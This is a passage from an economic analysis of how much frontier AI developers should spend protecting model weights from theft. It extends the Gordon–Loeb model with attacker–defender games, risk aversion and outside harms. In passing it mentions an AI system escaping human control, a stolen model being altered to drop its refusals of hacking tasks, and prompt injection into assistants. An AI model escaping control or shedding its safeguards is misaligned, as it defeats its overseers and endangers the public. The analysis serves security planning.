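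The calculation also assumes that the $1.2 billion cost recurs every year, which is reasonable for salaries and slower research. If the money buys lasting buildings and equipment, only their yearly cost counts, as in the version by Krutilla and colleagues. With the 10 percent return and 25 percent depreciation used earlier, that cost is $420 million, or 21 percent of the expected loss, so the programme no longer exceeds the ceiling.

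A developer may not know whether its spending follows a smooth curve or a threshold. Suppose that, if there is no threshold, the $1.2 billion programme follows the class I curve. Spending the full amount would then leave the developer $288 million worse off than the best budget for that curve. The reverse mistake, spending $500 million when only the finished programme works, would leave it $1.1 billion worse off than the best choice. Because the second mistake is more expensive, the developer should complete the programme if it thinks the chance of a threshold is above about 22 percent. So a developer could reasonably spend more than the ceiling even if it believes the ceiling probably holds.

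### What a security dollar achieves

The productivity of spending, α, has the least evidence of any input. Naldi and Flamini (2017), in *Calibration of the Gordon-Loeb Models for the Probability of Security Breaches*, call estimating it an "elusive issue". They propose fitting it by least squares to a record of past spending and the losses observed in the same period. A frontier developer has the spending figures but no known thefts from which to calculate losses.

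The table uses class I and the baseline loss. Halving the chance that an attack succeeds costs 1/α. The best budget does not depend much on α over a fairly wide range.

| Cost of halving the chance of success | Best budget | Success chance left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $414m | 28.3% | $1.83bn |
| $500m | $500m | 20.0% | $1.50bn |
| $250m | $457m | 14.1% | $1.16bn |
| $125m | $375m | 10.0% | $0.88bn |
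| $10m | $131m | 2.8% | $0.27bn |

Between the first and fourth rows, productivity changes eightfold, but the best budget stays between $375 million and $500 million. The weights are not equally safe afterwards, however. If halving an attack's chance of success costs $2 billion or more, the best budget is zero.

The last row corresponds to an assumption in *SECAdvisor* (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023), which presents a planning tool that applies the Gordon–Loeb model to ordinary companies. One breach function in the paper is based on an estimate by two executives at a hypothetical company. Under that function, halving the chance of a breach always costs 0.1 percent of the potential loss. For a $10 billion loss that is $10 million, which seems very optimistic for a defence against intelligence services.

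Under this function, the best budget also grows in proportion to λ, so a developer with the $0.33 billion loss should spend about $4 million instead of the zero in the earlier table. That zero therefore depends on the assumption that halving the risk costs about $500 million, however little the weights are worth. The assumption is plausible if the cost comes mostly from resisting a particular kind of attacker, but much less plausible if cheap measures are still available.

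### How vulnerable the weights are now

Under class I, the best budget rises with vulnerability, from $207 million when v is 20 percent to $500 million at 40 percent and $1 billion at 90 percent. Under class II, with the baseline α and L, the best budget is zero when v is below about 4 percent, $364 million at 20 percent, $1.08 billion at 60 percent, and zero again above about 85 percent.

When v is 90 percent, the best investment is $1 billion under class I and nothing under class II. This matters for weights because an attempt by a state could plausibly succeed that often. The results differ because class II assumes that spending removes a smaller share of the risk as v rises. Under class II, a billion dollars removes 74 percent of the risk when v is 40 percent but only 14 percent when v is 90 percent, whereas under class I it removes two-thirds in both cases. A developer shouldn't conclude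 from class II alone that a very exposed system is not worth defending, and should estimate how much of that system's risk a billion dollars would remove.

Published sensitivity analyses disagree on how accurately a firm needs to know its vulnerability, v. *Robustness of Optimal Investment Decisions in Mixed Insurance/Investment Cyber Risk Management* (Mazzoccoli and Naldi, 2020) found that a firm needs an accurate estimate of v but can tolerate larger errors in estimating the effectiveness of its investment, which agrees with the flat stretch above. *Optimal investment in cyber-security under cyber insurance for a multi-branch firm* (Mazzoccoli and Naldi, 2021) concluded that uncertainty about v has no significant effect on investment. Both studies combine security spending with insurance, and in the first, spending also earns a discount on the premium, so neither directly tests the calculation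 here.

### Which input to measure first

*Investing in Cybersecurity* says the model is limited most by imprecise estimates of two inputs, the value of the information and the probability of a breach. It suggests a simulation that varies them as future research. A small version of that simulation is possible for the baseline developer.

The calculation needs a way to compare its inputs. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) ranks inputs by their information value, meaning how much better a decision would turn out on average if the decision maker learned the input's true value first. An input that could not change the decision has an information value of zero, even if it greatly changes the expected outcome. Information value is measured in money, so it is also the most that a study of the input could be worth. Mazzoccoli and Naldi (2022), in *An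 Overview of Security Breach Probability Models*, instead advise taking most care over the parameters that most influence the breach probability. This advice can mislead when setting a budget, because α strongly affects the breach probability but barely affects the best budget.

The table applies this measure to the baseline, changing one input at a time. It uses class I except where the shape of the curve is the uncertain input. The possible values and their odds are invented. The odds for λ are the 60, 30 and 10 percent used above, and for each other input all values are equally likely.

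| Input | Possible values | Best budget for each | Most that learning the true value is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss given theft (λ) | $0.33bn, $10bn, $100bn | $0, $500m, $2.66bn | $726m |
| Vulnerability (v) | 10%, 40%, 90% | $0, $500m, $1.0bn | $160m |
| Threat probability (t) | 10%, 50%, 100% | $0, $500m, $914m | $156m |
| Shape of the curve | Smooth, threshold at $1.2bn | $500m, $1.2bn | $144m |
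| Cost of halving the success chance (1/α) | $1bn, $500m, $125m | $414m, $500m, $375m | $4m |

The first figure, $726 million, is how much the developer's average cost would fall if it could learn λ before setting its budget. Without knowing λ, it budgets for the average loss, and its spending and remaining loss add up to $1.80 billion on average. If it knew λ, it would spend nothing in the 60 percent case, $500 million in the 30 percent case and $2.66 billion in the 10 percent case, and its average cost would be $1.07 billion.

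λ comes first partly because its range is so wide, and the $100 billion case is debatable. With $18 billion in its place, the highest loss estimated earlier, the value of knowing λ falls to $206 million. That is still the largest figure in the table, but no longer by much. The order of v, t and the shape of the curve is too close to mean anything, and other odds could reverse it.

No study would measure any of these inputs exactly, so the real benefit of measuring them is smaller than the table's figures. Some inputs are also harder to measure than others. Hired attackers can test v, and they can attack a half-finished system to show whether it protects anything, but they can't show how much a theft would cost.

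The most useful thing to learn about λ is whether the $100 billion case is real. Settling that would be worth $592 million of the $726 million. The evidence would have to come from studying which rivals have enough computing power to use a stolen model, whether they would risk using it, and how much of the developer's lead they could close before its next model came out.

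## Attackers who respond to the defence

The Gordon–Loeb model holds the threat probability, t, constant, so security spending changes how often attackers succeed but not how often or how hard they try. This assumption is reasonable for indiscriminate attacks such as email viruses, but much less so for a state that wants one company's weights. An intelligence service can decide whether an attempt is worth making, and try again if it fails.

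An attacker's reaction to the defence could make security spending either more or less valuable than the Gordon–Loeb model implies. A strong defence may deter the attacker, which removes a threat that the model treats as permanent. A weaker defence may only lead the attacker to try more often.

### How often a thief should try

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who makes this calculation. It simplifies a weapons deployment model developed at RAND around 1951. The defender first chooses its security spending, then the attacker sees the result and decides how many attempts to make. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds.

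A successful theft is worth G to the attacker, and each attempt costs c. After the defender's spending, each attempt succeeds with probability s, which is short for the breach function S(z, v). Ebel and Mitra write L for the loss given theft, which is λ here. Their model has no threat probability t, because the attacker decides whether to attack.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is

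T = 1 − (1 − s)^y

and the attacker's expected profit is GT − cy. The attacker keeps adding attempts until a little more effort brings in exactly what it costs:

−G ln(1 − s) × (1 − s)^y = c

The left side falls as y rises. If it is already no more than c when y is zero, the attacker makes no attempts at all. This happens when s is at or below

1 − e^(−c/G)

which is the deterrence threshold. When G is much larger than c, the threshold is close to c/G. A thief who stands to gain ten times the cost of an attempt will stay away only if fewer than about one attempt in ten succeeds.

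Above the threshold, solving the same equation for (1 − s)^y gives the chance of theft when the attacker makes the most profitable number of attempts:

T* = 1 + 1/((G/c) ln(1 − s))

The logarithm is negative, so T* is below 1. A thief who succeeds once in every 1/s attempts pays an average of c/s per success, and T* is roughly 1 − (c/s)/G. Security spending works by raising the price of a success, and the thief gives up when that price reaches the gain, G.

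As the defence improves, the number of attempts rises at first, because a determined thief makes up for worse odds by trying more often, and falls only when the odds become poor enough. At the peak, the thief spends 1/e of G, so a 37 percent rule applies to attackers too. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, the 2022 version of the same work, warns that a partial defence may therefore increase the defender's expected loss. This is true only if the loss includes security spending, because by the formula for T*, a lower s always means a lower chance of theft, even when it attracts more attempts.

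### All in, some or none

The defender chooses z to minimise λT* + z, the expected loss plus the spending. Ebel and Mitra prove that, for a broad group of log-convex breach functions, the best choice always takes one of three forms:

- "All in": spend exactly enough to reach the deterrence threshold. They call this sum the price of deterrence.
- "Some": spend a smaller amount and accept that attacks will continue.
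- "None": spend nothing more.

The choice depends partly on the initial vulnerability, v, and partly on the "effective loss to gain ratio", which is λ divided by G/c when each unit of defensive effort costs a dollar. If this ratio is high enough, deterrence is best at every level of vulnerability. When the thief gains far more than the developer loses, the ratio is low, which favours spending nothing. The state in the earlier table of thieves is an extreme case, gaining $16.7 billion while costing the developer $0.07 billion.

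A small rise in vulnerability can change the best budget from the full cost of deterrence to nothing. In one class II example, λ and G are both $100,000 and each attempt costs $10,000. The cost of deterrence rises with v and exceeds the expected loss from doing nothing once v passes about 0.80. By the model's formulas, the best budget to protect against a $100,000 loss is about $94,000 just below that point and zero just above it. Spending only part of the sum doesn't help enough, because the attacker would respond with more attempts.

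In a class I example with β = 1.1, the best choice changes from deterrence to no investment at a vulnerability of about 0.65, and then to a very small investment above about 0.92.

A rational defender never spends more than the expected loss it would suffer without added spending, but that loss now depends on how the attacker reacts. Because repeated attempts can bring the chance of theft close to 1, the spending limit can be close to λ. Ebel and Mitra conclude that the Gordon–Loeb budget is generally too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. Their numerical examples use invented inputs, so they show that this can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

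Every breach function in these results is log-convex, which guarantees the 37 percent ceiling when the threat is fixed. The ceiling fails here because T*, the chance of a theft over the whole contest, has a different shape from the chance that one attempt succeeds. T* reaches zero at a finite level of spending, as Willemson's function does, and the last dollars before that point remove all the remaining risk.

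### The baseline with a thief who reacts

To repeat the worked calculation with such a thief, we keep the vulnerability at 40 percent, the loss given theft at $10 billion, and the earlier values of α in both breach functions. Suppose each attempt costs the thief $1 billion, the upper limit of the budget RAND assigns to a top-priority state operation, and a success is worth $10 billion to the thief.

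Without added spending, the thief makes about 3.2 attempts and gets the weights 80 percent of the time. The model allows fractions of an attempt, which are best read as more or less intense effort. The expected loss is $8.04 billion, about four times the $2 billion of the fixed-threat calculation. Replacing a 50 percent chance of an attempt with a certain one doubles the expected loss to $4 billion, and repeated attempts roughly double it again.

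The deterrence threshold is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. Reaching it costs $1.06 billion under the class II function, v^(αz+1), and $1.60 billion under the class I function, v/(αz + 1). In each case, that amount is the best budget. The table shows the class II developer approaching the threshold.

| Added spending | Success chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of theft | Spending plus expected loss |
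|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 3.2 | 80% | $8.04bn |
| $0.38bn | 23.8% | 3.7 | 63% | $6.70bn |
| $0.74bn | 14.7% | 2.9 | 37% | $4.45bn |
| $0.90bn | 11.8% | 1.8 | 20% | $2.92bn |
| $1.06bn | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $1.06bn |

The third row shows the best budget from the fixed-threat calculation, which equals the 37 percent ceiling. A developer that spent only this amount would face a 37 percent chance of theft, instead of the 7.4 percent it expected. Spending another $0.32 billion would eliminate the risk and prevent $3.7 billion of expected loss.

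The advice changes abruptly if the weights start out more exposed. Under class II, a developer with a vulnerability of 85 percent should spend $9.1 billion on deterrence, while one with a vulnerability of 86 percent should spend nothing. No developer knows its vulnerability that precisely. Near this threshold, the two choices cost almost the same in total, so a developer that picks the wrong one loses little money on average. However, the thief is far more likely to get the weights if the developer spends nothing.

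### When the thief gains ten times as much

If the weights are worth $100 billion to the thief and everything else stays the same, the deterrence threshold falls to 1 percent. Under class II, reaching it costs $2.72 billion, which is still the best choice even though it exceeds the expected loss in the fixed-threat calculation. Under class I, reaching it would cost $19.6 billion, about twice the developer's loss from a theft, and the best budget is zero.

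| Thief's gain (G) | Chance of theft, no added spending | Expected loss | Price of deterrence, class II (share of expected loss) | Price of deterrence, class I (share of expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | 61% | $6.1bn | $0.58bn (10%) | $0.60bn (10%) |
| $10bn | 80% | $8.0bn | $1.06bn (13%) | $1.60bn (20%) |
| $50bn | 96% | $9.6bn | $2.21bn (23%) | $9.60bn (just under 100%) |
| $100bn | 98% | $9.8bn | $2.72bn (28%) | $19.60bn (200%) |

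The reversal occurs because the two curves raise the thief's average cost per successful theft in different ways. That cost starts at $2.5 billion, since each attempt costs $1 billion and 40 percent succeed. It has to reach about $100 billion. Under class I, every $1 billion spent on security adds $5 billion to the thief's cost, so closing the gap takes almost $20 billion. Under class II, every $1.69 billion spent on security multiplies the thief's cost by ten, so the required fortyfold increase takes only $2.7 billion.

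Class I also shows why the best budget can approach the entire loss. Each dollar prevents about $5 of expected loss when G is $10 billion, $1 when it is $50 billion and 50 cents when it is $100 billion, however much the developer has already spent. The developer should therefore pay the full price of deterrence when G is $50 billion or less. That price reaches $9.6 billion when G is $50 billion. From about $51 billion upwards, the developer should spend nothing. Between $50 billion and $51 billion, partial spending is best, but only by a negligible margin.

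Under class II, later dollars prevent more loss than earlier ones. With G at $100 billion, the first dollar prevents 35 cents of expected loss and the last one before deterrence prevents almost $14. A developer that followed the usual Gordon–Loeb test, stopping when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss, would spend nothing and end up $7 billion worse off than if it had spent enough to deter the attacker. Stopping partway, at $736 million, would reduce the chance of theft only from 98 to 94 percent and leave the developer about $0.3 billion worse off than if it had spent nothing.

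A developer that used the wrong curve lost less than $50 million when the threat was fixed, but the same mistake costs billions when the thief gains $100 billion. This is because the curves give different costs for cutting the risk fortyfold, and there is no evidence to choose between them.

### Thirty-seven percent of which loss?

The 37 percent could apply to either of two expected losses. The first, $2 billion, assumes a fixed threat. The second, which accounts for the thief's reaction, is $8 billion or more in the baseline.

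If the developer estimates its loss from a fixed threat, the class II budget of $1.06 billion is 53 percent of that loss and the class I budget of $1.60 billion is 80 percent, so both exceed the 37 percent limit. If the estimate already allows for how a thief would respond, the budgets are 13 percent and 20 percent of the loss, and both fall within the limit. When G is $100 billion, the class II budget is 136 percent of the first estimate and 28 percent of the second.

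The rule can fail even with the larger base. Under class I, the best budget exceeds 37 percent of that base once G passes about $18 billion, and reaches nearly 100 percent at $50 billion. A developer that uses the rule should at least say whether its estimate of the chance of theft allows for repeated attempts. An estimate based on one attempt a year, or on how often thieves attacked when the weights were less valuable, probably does not.

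### Repeated attempts

The results depend heavily on the assumption that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. This assumption may be too pessimistic, because an attacker who fails may learn that the defence is beyond its abilities, and the developer may learn what to fix. In the extreme case, one attacker's attempts either all succeed or all fail, so repeated attempts don't raise its chance of success.

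The assumption may also be too optimistic. In the model, the thief commits in advance to a number of attempts and pays for all of them even if the first succeeds. If the thief can instead stop after a success, and each attempt is worth more than it costs, the thief will continue until it has the weights. The table compares the three possibilities, with budgets listed for class I and then class II.

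| How attempts work | Chance of theft, no added spending (G = $10bn) | Best budget, G = $10bn | Best budget, G = $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, number fixed in advance | 80% | $1.60bn / $1.06bn | $0 / $2.72bn |
| Independent, thief stops after a success | 100% | $1.50bn / $1.02bn | $0 / $2.71bn |
| All succeed or fail together | 40% | $1.50bn / $1.02bn | $0.91bn / $1.25bn |

For a gain of $10 billion, deterrence is the best choice in every row and costs about the same. For a gain of $100 billion, the reversal disappears in the last row because the thief makes one attempt whatever the developer does within reason. The Gordon–Loeb model then applies again, with t equal to 1. The developer's expected loss is $4 billion, and its best budget is 23 or 31 percent of that, which is within the 37 percent ceiling.

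Real attempts probably lie between these extremes. A state that fails to break in through software can still bribe an employee, and whether one method works has little bearing on whether the other does. But states carry out few top-priority operations, which limits how often they can try again.

### What each side knows

The developer has to know G/c to aim for the threshold. Suppose it believes that G is $10 billion and spends exactly enough to deter such a thief. If it has underestimated G/c, the chance of theft is 1 minus the ratio of the assumed G/c to the true one. If G is really $20 billion, the thief succeeds half the time and the expected loss is $5 billion. Preparing for $20 billion when G is really $10 billion wastes $0.5 billion under class II and $2 billion under class I. A developer that intends to deter should therefore aim well below its best estimate of the threshold. The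 margin may have to be large, since estimates of a state's gain are very speculative.

Deterrence also requires the thief to know how strong the defence is. Ebel and Mitra assume that it finds out through reconnaissance. If it doesn't, it may attack a target that it would otherwise have left alone. A thief that still believed that 40 percent of attempts succeed would make its 3.2 attempts on a developer that had reached the 9.5 percent threshold, and would get the weights 27 percent of the time. A developer therefore has a reason to show outsiders that its security is good, although details about the defences could help an attacker. Each side could also gain by misleading the other about G and λ, which Ebel and Mitra leave to future work.

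### Motives and costs

For a government, which does not steal weights for profit in the ordinary sense, G can stand for the most it would be willing to pay for them. Outsiders cannot observe that figure, and it could rise quickly if the government came to fear losing a military race. Officials may also order an operation for prestige, or because a rival agency has failed. Ebel and Mitra suggest a worst-case analysis to allow for an irrational attacker, to whom the deterrence threshold does not apply. Security spending would still lower that attacker's chance of success, as in the fixed-threat model.

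The cost per attempt is just as uncertain, and $1 billion may be far too high for a state that already has the tools and staff. If an attempt costs $10 million, RAND's upper limit for a standard state operation, and still succeeds 40 percent of the time, a gain of $10 billion is 1,000 times the cost and the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. Deterrence would then cost $4.4 billion under class II and about $200 billion under class I, where the developer should spend nothing. The thief would make about 12 attempts for $122 million, a small sum for a leading cyber power.

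*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which may lower c, the cost of each attempt, further. Governments can raise c by threatening sanctions or retaliation. If such threats doubled it from $1 billion to $2 billion, a thief with $10 billion to gain would behave like one with $5 billion to gain in the earlier table. The cost of deterrence would fall from $1.60 billion to $0.60 billion under class I, without any improvement in the developer's own defences.

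A single threshold also cannot represent every attacker. A developer that has deterred a state that must spend $1 billion on each attempt may still attract an insider who can copy the files for almost nothing. The attacker with the highest G/c determines the threshold, and spending that works against a foreign agency may do little to stop an employee.

### Other targets

Ebel and Mitra's model has one defender, but a thief who wants a frontier AI model can choose among several developers. That lowers G for each developer. If the thief could steal an equally good model from a less secure rival at an average cost of $3 billion, G would be at most $3 billion. Deterrence would then cost the developer about $0.2 billion under class I and $0.25 billion under class II.

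The developer can spend less on deterrence in this case because the thief goes to the rival instead. If the rival responds by improving its own security, stealing from it becomes more expensive, G rises again, and both developers must spend more to deter theft. A budget that looks sufficient while a competitor is careless may therefore be too small a year later. The thief is less likely to switch targets when one developer has a clear lead, because no other target is then as good.

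### Threats that vary in other ways

A threat can change over time without responding to the defence. Callegaro and colleagues model clustered attacks, where each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. Their example organisation faces about 60 attacks a year and loses an average of $10,000 when one succeeds. With no added spending, it loses about $395,000 a year. With the best policy, which raises spending during a burst of attacks, it loses about $142,000, not counting the cost of the security.

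Most of that benefit does not depend on reacting to bursts. The adaptive policy's net benefit is up to 15 percent higher than that of the best constant rate of spending when the organisation starts with little protection, and 2.6 percent higher when it starts with a lot. For an organisation that starts with no protection, the adaptive policy does at most 0.6 percent better than a plan that ignores the bursts but uses the right average number of attacks. A plan based on the attack rate in quiet periods does much worse, by 7.6 to 11.4 percent.

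This suggests that the average threat matters more to a developer than its timing. But the example has frequent attacks and small losses, whereas a single theft of weights could cause most of the damage. The model also assumes that a good defence never makes attackers give up, so it cannot show whether deterrence is worth buying.

A more recent model does include that reaction. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems in use, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. They do not consider the theft of weights. The defender pays to find flaws before an attacker does and to repair the system faster after a successful attack. The attacker then chooses how hard to search for a flaw.

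The attacker gives up when the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold. As in Ebel and Mitra's model, that threshold rises with the value of an attack and falls with its cost. The defender's best budget differs from the one in their model because the chance of a successful attack falls with the square root of the product of the two rates, so early improvements achieve the most. Total cost is then a convex function of spending, and partial investment is often best. In one numerical case, the defender pays for both discovery and repair and still suffers a successful attack one time in three. Ebel and Mitra's all-or-nothing budgets therefore result from how they describe repeated attempts, and other models in which attackers react need not produce them.

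In this model too, the best level of spending can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss. With Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative numbers, which are not calibrated to real attacks, the expected loss before any added spending is 4 units. If faster repair is too expensive and discovery is just cheap enough to make deterrence worthwhile, the defender should spend 3 units on discovery, or 75 percent of the expected loss.

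Fast repair helps when an attacker benefits only while the flaw remains open. Someone who has copied the weights keeps them after the developer closes the flaw, so the developer has to rely almost entirely on preventing copying. The nearest substitute for repair is to release a better model sooner.

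## Losses that are catastrophic or fall on others

Releasing a better model may win back a developer's customers, but it doesn't help people whom a thief harms with the stolen one. The calculations so far count only the developer's loss. They also treat a loss of $100 billion as ten times as bad as a loss of $10 billion. Both simplifications come from Gordon and Loeb's model, which they intended for moderate losses.

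### What the 2002 paper excludes

Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss from a theft, λ, is finite and below some very large number M, which they do not specify. They write that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases in which a loss could be catastrophic.

Their reason is that risk neutrality becomes unrealistic once a loss reaches M. A risk-neutral firm doesn't care whether it pays $1 billion for certain or takes a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion. If losing $100 billion would ruin the firm, most decision makers would rather pay the $1 billion. Gordon and Loeb say the best budget would then rise with the decision maker's aversion to risk, but they leave out the analysis. They also concede that huge losses are hard to estimate.

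Whether a loss is catastrophic depends on who bears it. A $10 billion loss would bankrupt many companies, but it is less than 1 percent of the value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion.

### Do model weights fall under the exclusion?

If only the developer's own loss counts, the Gordon–Loeb model mostly applies to weights today. The earlier estimates of that loss ran from $33 million to $18 billion, and a company worth $1.5 trillion could survive a loss anywhere in that range. Only a theft that threatened the company's survival would clearly be catastrophic for its owners.

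The harm to everyone else is harder to estimate because there has been no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights by an outsider. The nearest evidence is the Hugging Face breach described earlier, because OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and a thief could do the same to a stolen model. The breach was serious, but its losses were well within the range that companies and insurers already deal with.

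The catastrophic cases are hypothetical. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) imagines people using expert-level AI to invent a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare. Stolen model weights need not stay rare, because each thief can copy them.

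Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. This estimate includes risks that don't require theft. An AI system could escape human control on the developer's own computers, and a malicious customer could misuse a model without stealing it. The risk that better protection of weights would remove could therefore be much smaller than the total.

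There are other good arguments that the danger is overstated. Criminals can already download open-weight models, so a theft adds only the harm made possible by the stolen model's greater capability, and only until an equally good model is free to download. Even with a design for a virus, they would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to produce it. And a government that steals a model for its intelligence service has little reason to start a pandemic.

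These arguments are strongest for a model that is slightly better than the free ones. They are weaker for a model whose developer withholds it or blocks some of its abilities, because no free model is as dangerous. So the exclusion applies once a model is capable enough that a small group could kill large numbers of people with a stolen copy but not without one. Public evidence does not settle whether any current model has reached that point, and a developer can't rule it out for the models it will be protecting in two years.

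### A developer that fears ruin

A standard way to represent risk aversion is to assume that a firm values its wealth by the logarithm of the amount. Losing half its wealth is then equally bad whether the firm starts with $20 billion or $2 billion. A developer worth W chooses its added spending, z, to maximise

p(z) ln(W − λ − z) + (1 − p(z)) ln(W − z)

where p(z) = tS(z, v) is the chance of a theft after that spending. The table applies this to the worked calculation, with its $10 billion loss given theft, its $2 billion expected loss and its class II breach function. A risk-neutral developer would spend $736 million, exactly at the 37 percent ceiling.

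| Developer's worth (W) | Best budget | Share of expected loss | Most it would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5tn | $738m | 36.9% | $2.01bn |
| $100bn | $769m | 38.4% | $2.09bn |
| $20bn | $949m | 47.5% | $2.59bn |
| $12bn | $1,204m | 60.2% | $3.61bn |
| $11bn | $732m | 36.6% | $4.19bn |

Risk aversion can therefore raise the best budget well above 37 percent of expected loss, but only if a theft would destroy a large part of the developer's value. For the largest developer, risk aversion adds $2 million to the budget. Even if the loss were $100 billion, risk aversion would raise that developer's budget only from $2.43 billion to about $2.45 billion.

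In the last row, risk aversion slightly lowers the best budget, contrary to Gordon and Loeb's remark that it raises it. A developer worth $11 billion would have $1 billion left after a theft, and security spending comes out of that $1 billion. If it spends heavily and the theft happens anyway, it has almost nothing left. So it spends slightly less than a risk-neutral firm would, although it would pay twice the expected loss to eliminate the risk.

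In the first four rows, the budget is between 33 and 37 percent of what the developer would pay to remove the risk. A risk-averse firm could therefore apply the rule roughly as before, using that amount in place of expected loss. This doesn't hold in general, because a more risk-averse firm's budget can exceed 37 percent of that amount too.

Managers may also fear a theft more than shareholders do. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) studied major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. They found that such breaches often led to changes among senior executives but usually had no significant long-term effect on the companies' financial performance. An executive who expects to lose their job over a theft might spend more on security than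 a well-diversified shareholder would want.

### Losses with no stable average

The Gordon–Loeb model needs an average loss. For some patterns of loss, that average depends almost entirely on the worst case the analyst is willing to consider.

Suppose no theft costs society less than $1 billion, and the chance that a theft costs more than x billion dollars is

1/√x

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5. Half of all thefts cost less than $4 billion, one in ten costs more than $100 billion, and about one in 32 costs more than $1 trillion. If there is an upper limit of C billion dollars, and every larger loss counts as C, the average loss in billions is

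2√C − 1

Without a limit, the average is infinite. The table uses the worked calculation's 20 percent yearly chance of theft and its two breach functions.

| Largest possible loss | Average loss | 37 percent ceiling | Best budget, class I | Best budget, class II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $19bn | $1.4bn | $0.9bn | $1.2bn |
| $1tn | $62bn | $4.6bn | $2.0bn | $2.1bn |
| $10tn | $199bn | $14.6bn | $4.0bn | $2.9bn |
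| $100tn | $632bn | $46.5bn | $7.4bn | $3.8bn |

Raising the maximum loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion does not change the loss from 31 of every 32 thefts, but it multiplies the average loss and the Gordon–Loeb ceiling on spending by ten. Optimal budgets rise by a smaller factor because the optimal share of the expected loss falls as the loss grows, though the class I budget still almost quadruples.

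US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, according to Jones. At that value, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths and $100 trillion to 10 million. Choosing the limit therefore means deciding which scale of disaster a stolen model could contribute to, which cannot be determined from accounting data.

A longer record of losses would not help much either. With an exponent of 0.5, the average of past losses doesn't converge as the record grows, because sooner or later a single loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. A record ten times as long tends to have an average about ten times as high. A government that estimated the danger from a few early thefts that did little damage would almost certainly underestimate it.

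These results depend on the exponent, and 0.5 is only an illustration. With an exponent of 1.5, very large losses are much rarer, and the average is about $3 billion whether the limit is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Whenever the exponent is above 1, the average is finite even without a limit. With no confirmed thefts to study, nobody can estimate the exponent for model weights, so using one average loss in a calculation requires an assumption about it.

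### A firm cannot lose more than it is worth

A company's shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, because they do not have to pay the company's remaining debts or compensate its victims themselves. If a theft did $100 trillion of damage, the owners of a developer worth $1.5 trillion would lose at most $1.5 trillion, even if the courts held the company responsible for all the damage.

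The next table gives results for two developers and for society, with the same Pareto distribution and total harm capped at $100 trillion. The results rest on the generous assumption that each developer has to pay for all the harm until it runs out of money.

| Who sets the budget | Average loss counted | 37 percent ceiling | Best budget, class I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer worth $10bn | $5.3bn | $0.39bn | $0.23bn |
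| Developer worth $1.5tn | $76bn | $5.6bn | $2.3bn |
| Society | $632bn | $46.5bn | $7.4bn |

The large developer counts 12 percent of the average harm, and the small one counts less than 1 percent. The small developer therefore has much less reason to protect its weights, even if a thief could do just as much damage with them.

Limited liability also removes the owners' financial reason to make a disaster less severe if even the milder version would bankrupt the company. Suppose a $100 million measure would reduce the harm caused by a theft from $100 billion to $20 billion. The owners of a developer worth $10 billion would gain nothing from it, because they would lose $10 billion either way.

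Limited liability has the opposite effect to risk aversion. A developer worth $12 billion might spend 60 percent of its expected loss on security because it fears ruin, or far too little because its owners don't bear losses beyond the company's value. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a cautious founder or a group of diversified investors sets the budget.

Most developers would pay for much less of the harm than the table assumes. A victim would have to show that the developer was legally responsible for what a thief did with a stolen model, and if the thief works for a foreign government, victims may be unable to identify the model. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to gauge roughly how much harm falls on outsiders and how much of it the law makes companies bear, but no such cases exist for stolen frontier weights.

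### Counting the harm to outsiders

A theft can harm outsiders even when it costs the developer little and nobody goes bankrupt. Economists call such effects externalities. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a company whose poor security lets malicious software reach a business partner. The partner loses sales, but the company bears only the cost of its own repairs and lost customers.

Their 2015 paper *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, adds these losses to the Gordon–Loeb model. Let λ_E be the external loss, meaning the harm that a theft does to everyone except the developer, and let E = tλ_E, just as L = tλ. The best budget for society maximises

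(v − S(z, v))(L + E) − z

This is the original problem with L + E in place of L. For any log-convex breach function, the best budget for society, z_s, therefore satisfies

z_s ≤ (1/e) v(L + E)

The 37 percent ceiling still holds when outsiders also bear losses, but it applies to the total expected loss. If the developer would lose L and outsiders would lose E, the ceiling as a share of the developer's own expected loss is (1 + E/L)/e. This share exceeds 100 percent when outsiders would lose more than about 1.7 times as much as the developer. The table adds external losses to the worked calculation, in which the developer's own expected loss is $2 billion.

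| External loss (λ_E) | Ceiling | Best budget for society, class I | Share of developer's own expected loss | Best budget for society, class II | Share of developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.74bn | $0.50bn | 25% | $0.74bn | 37% |
| $10bn | $1.47bn | $0.91bn | 46% | $1.25bn | 62% |
| $90bn | $7.36bn | $2.66bn | 133% | $2.43bn | 121% |
| $990bn | $73.6bn | $9.50bn | 475% | $4.12bn | 206% |

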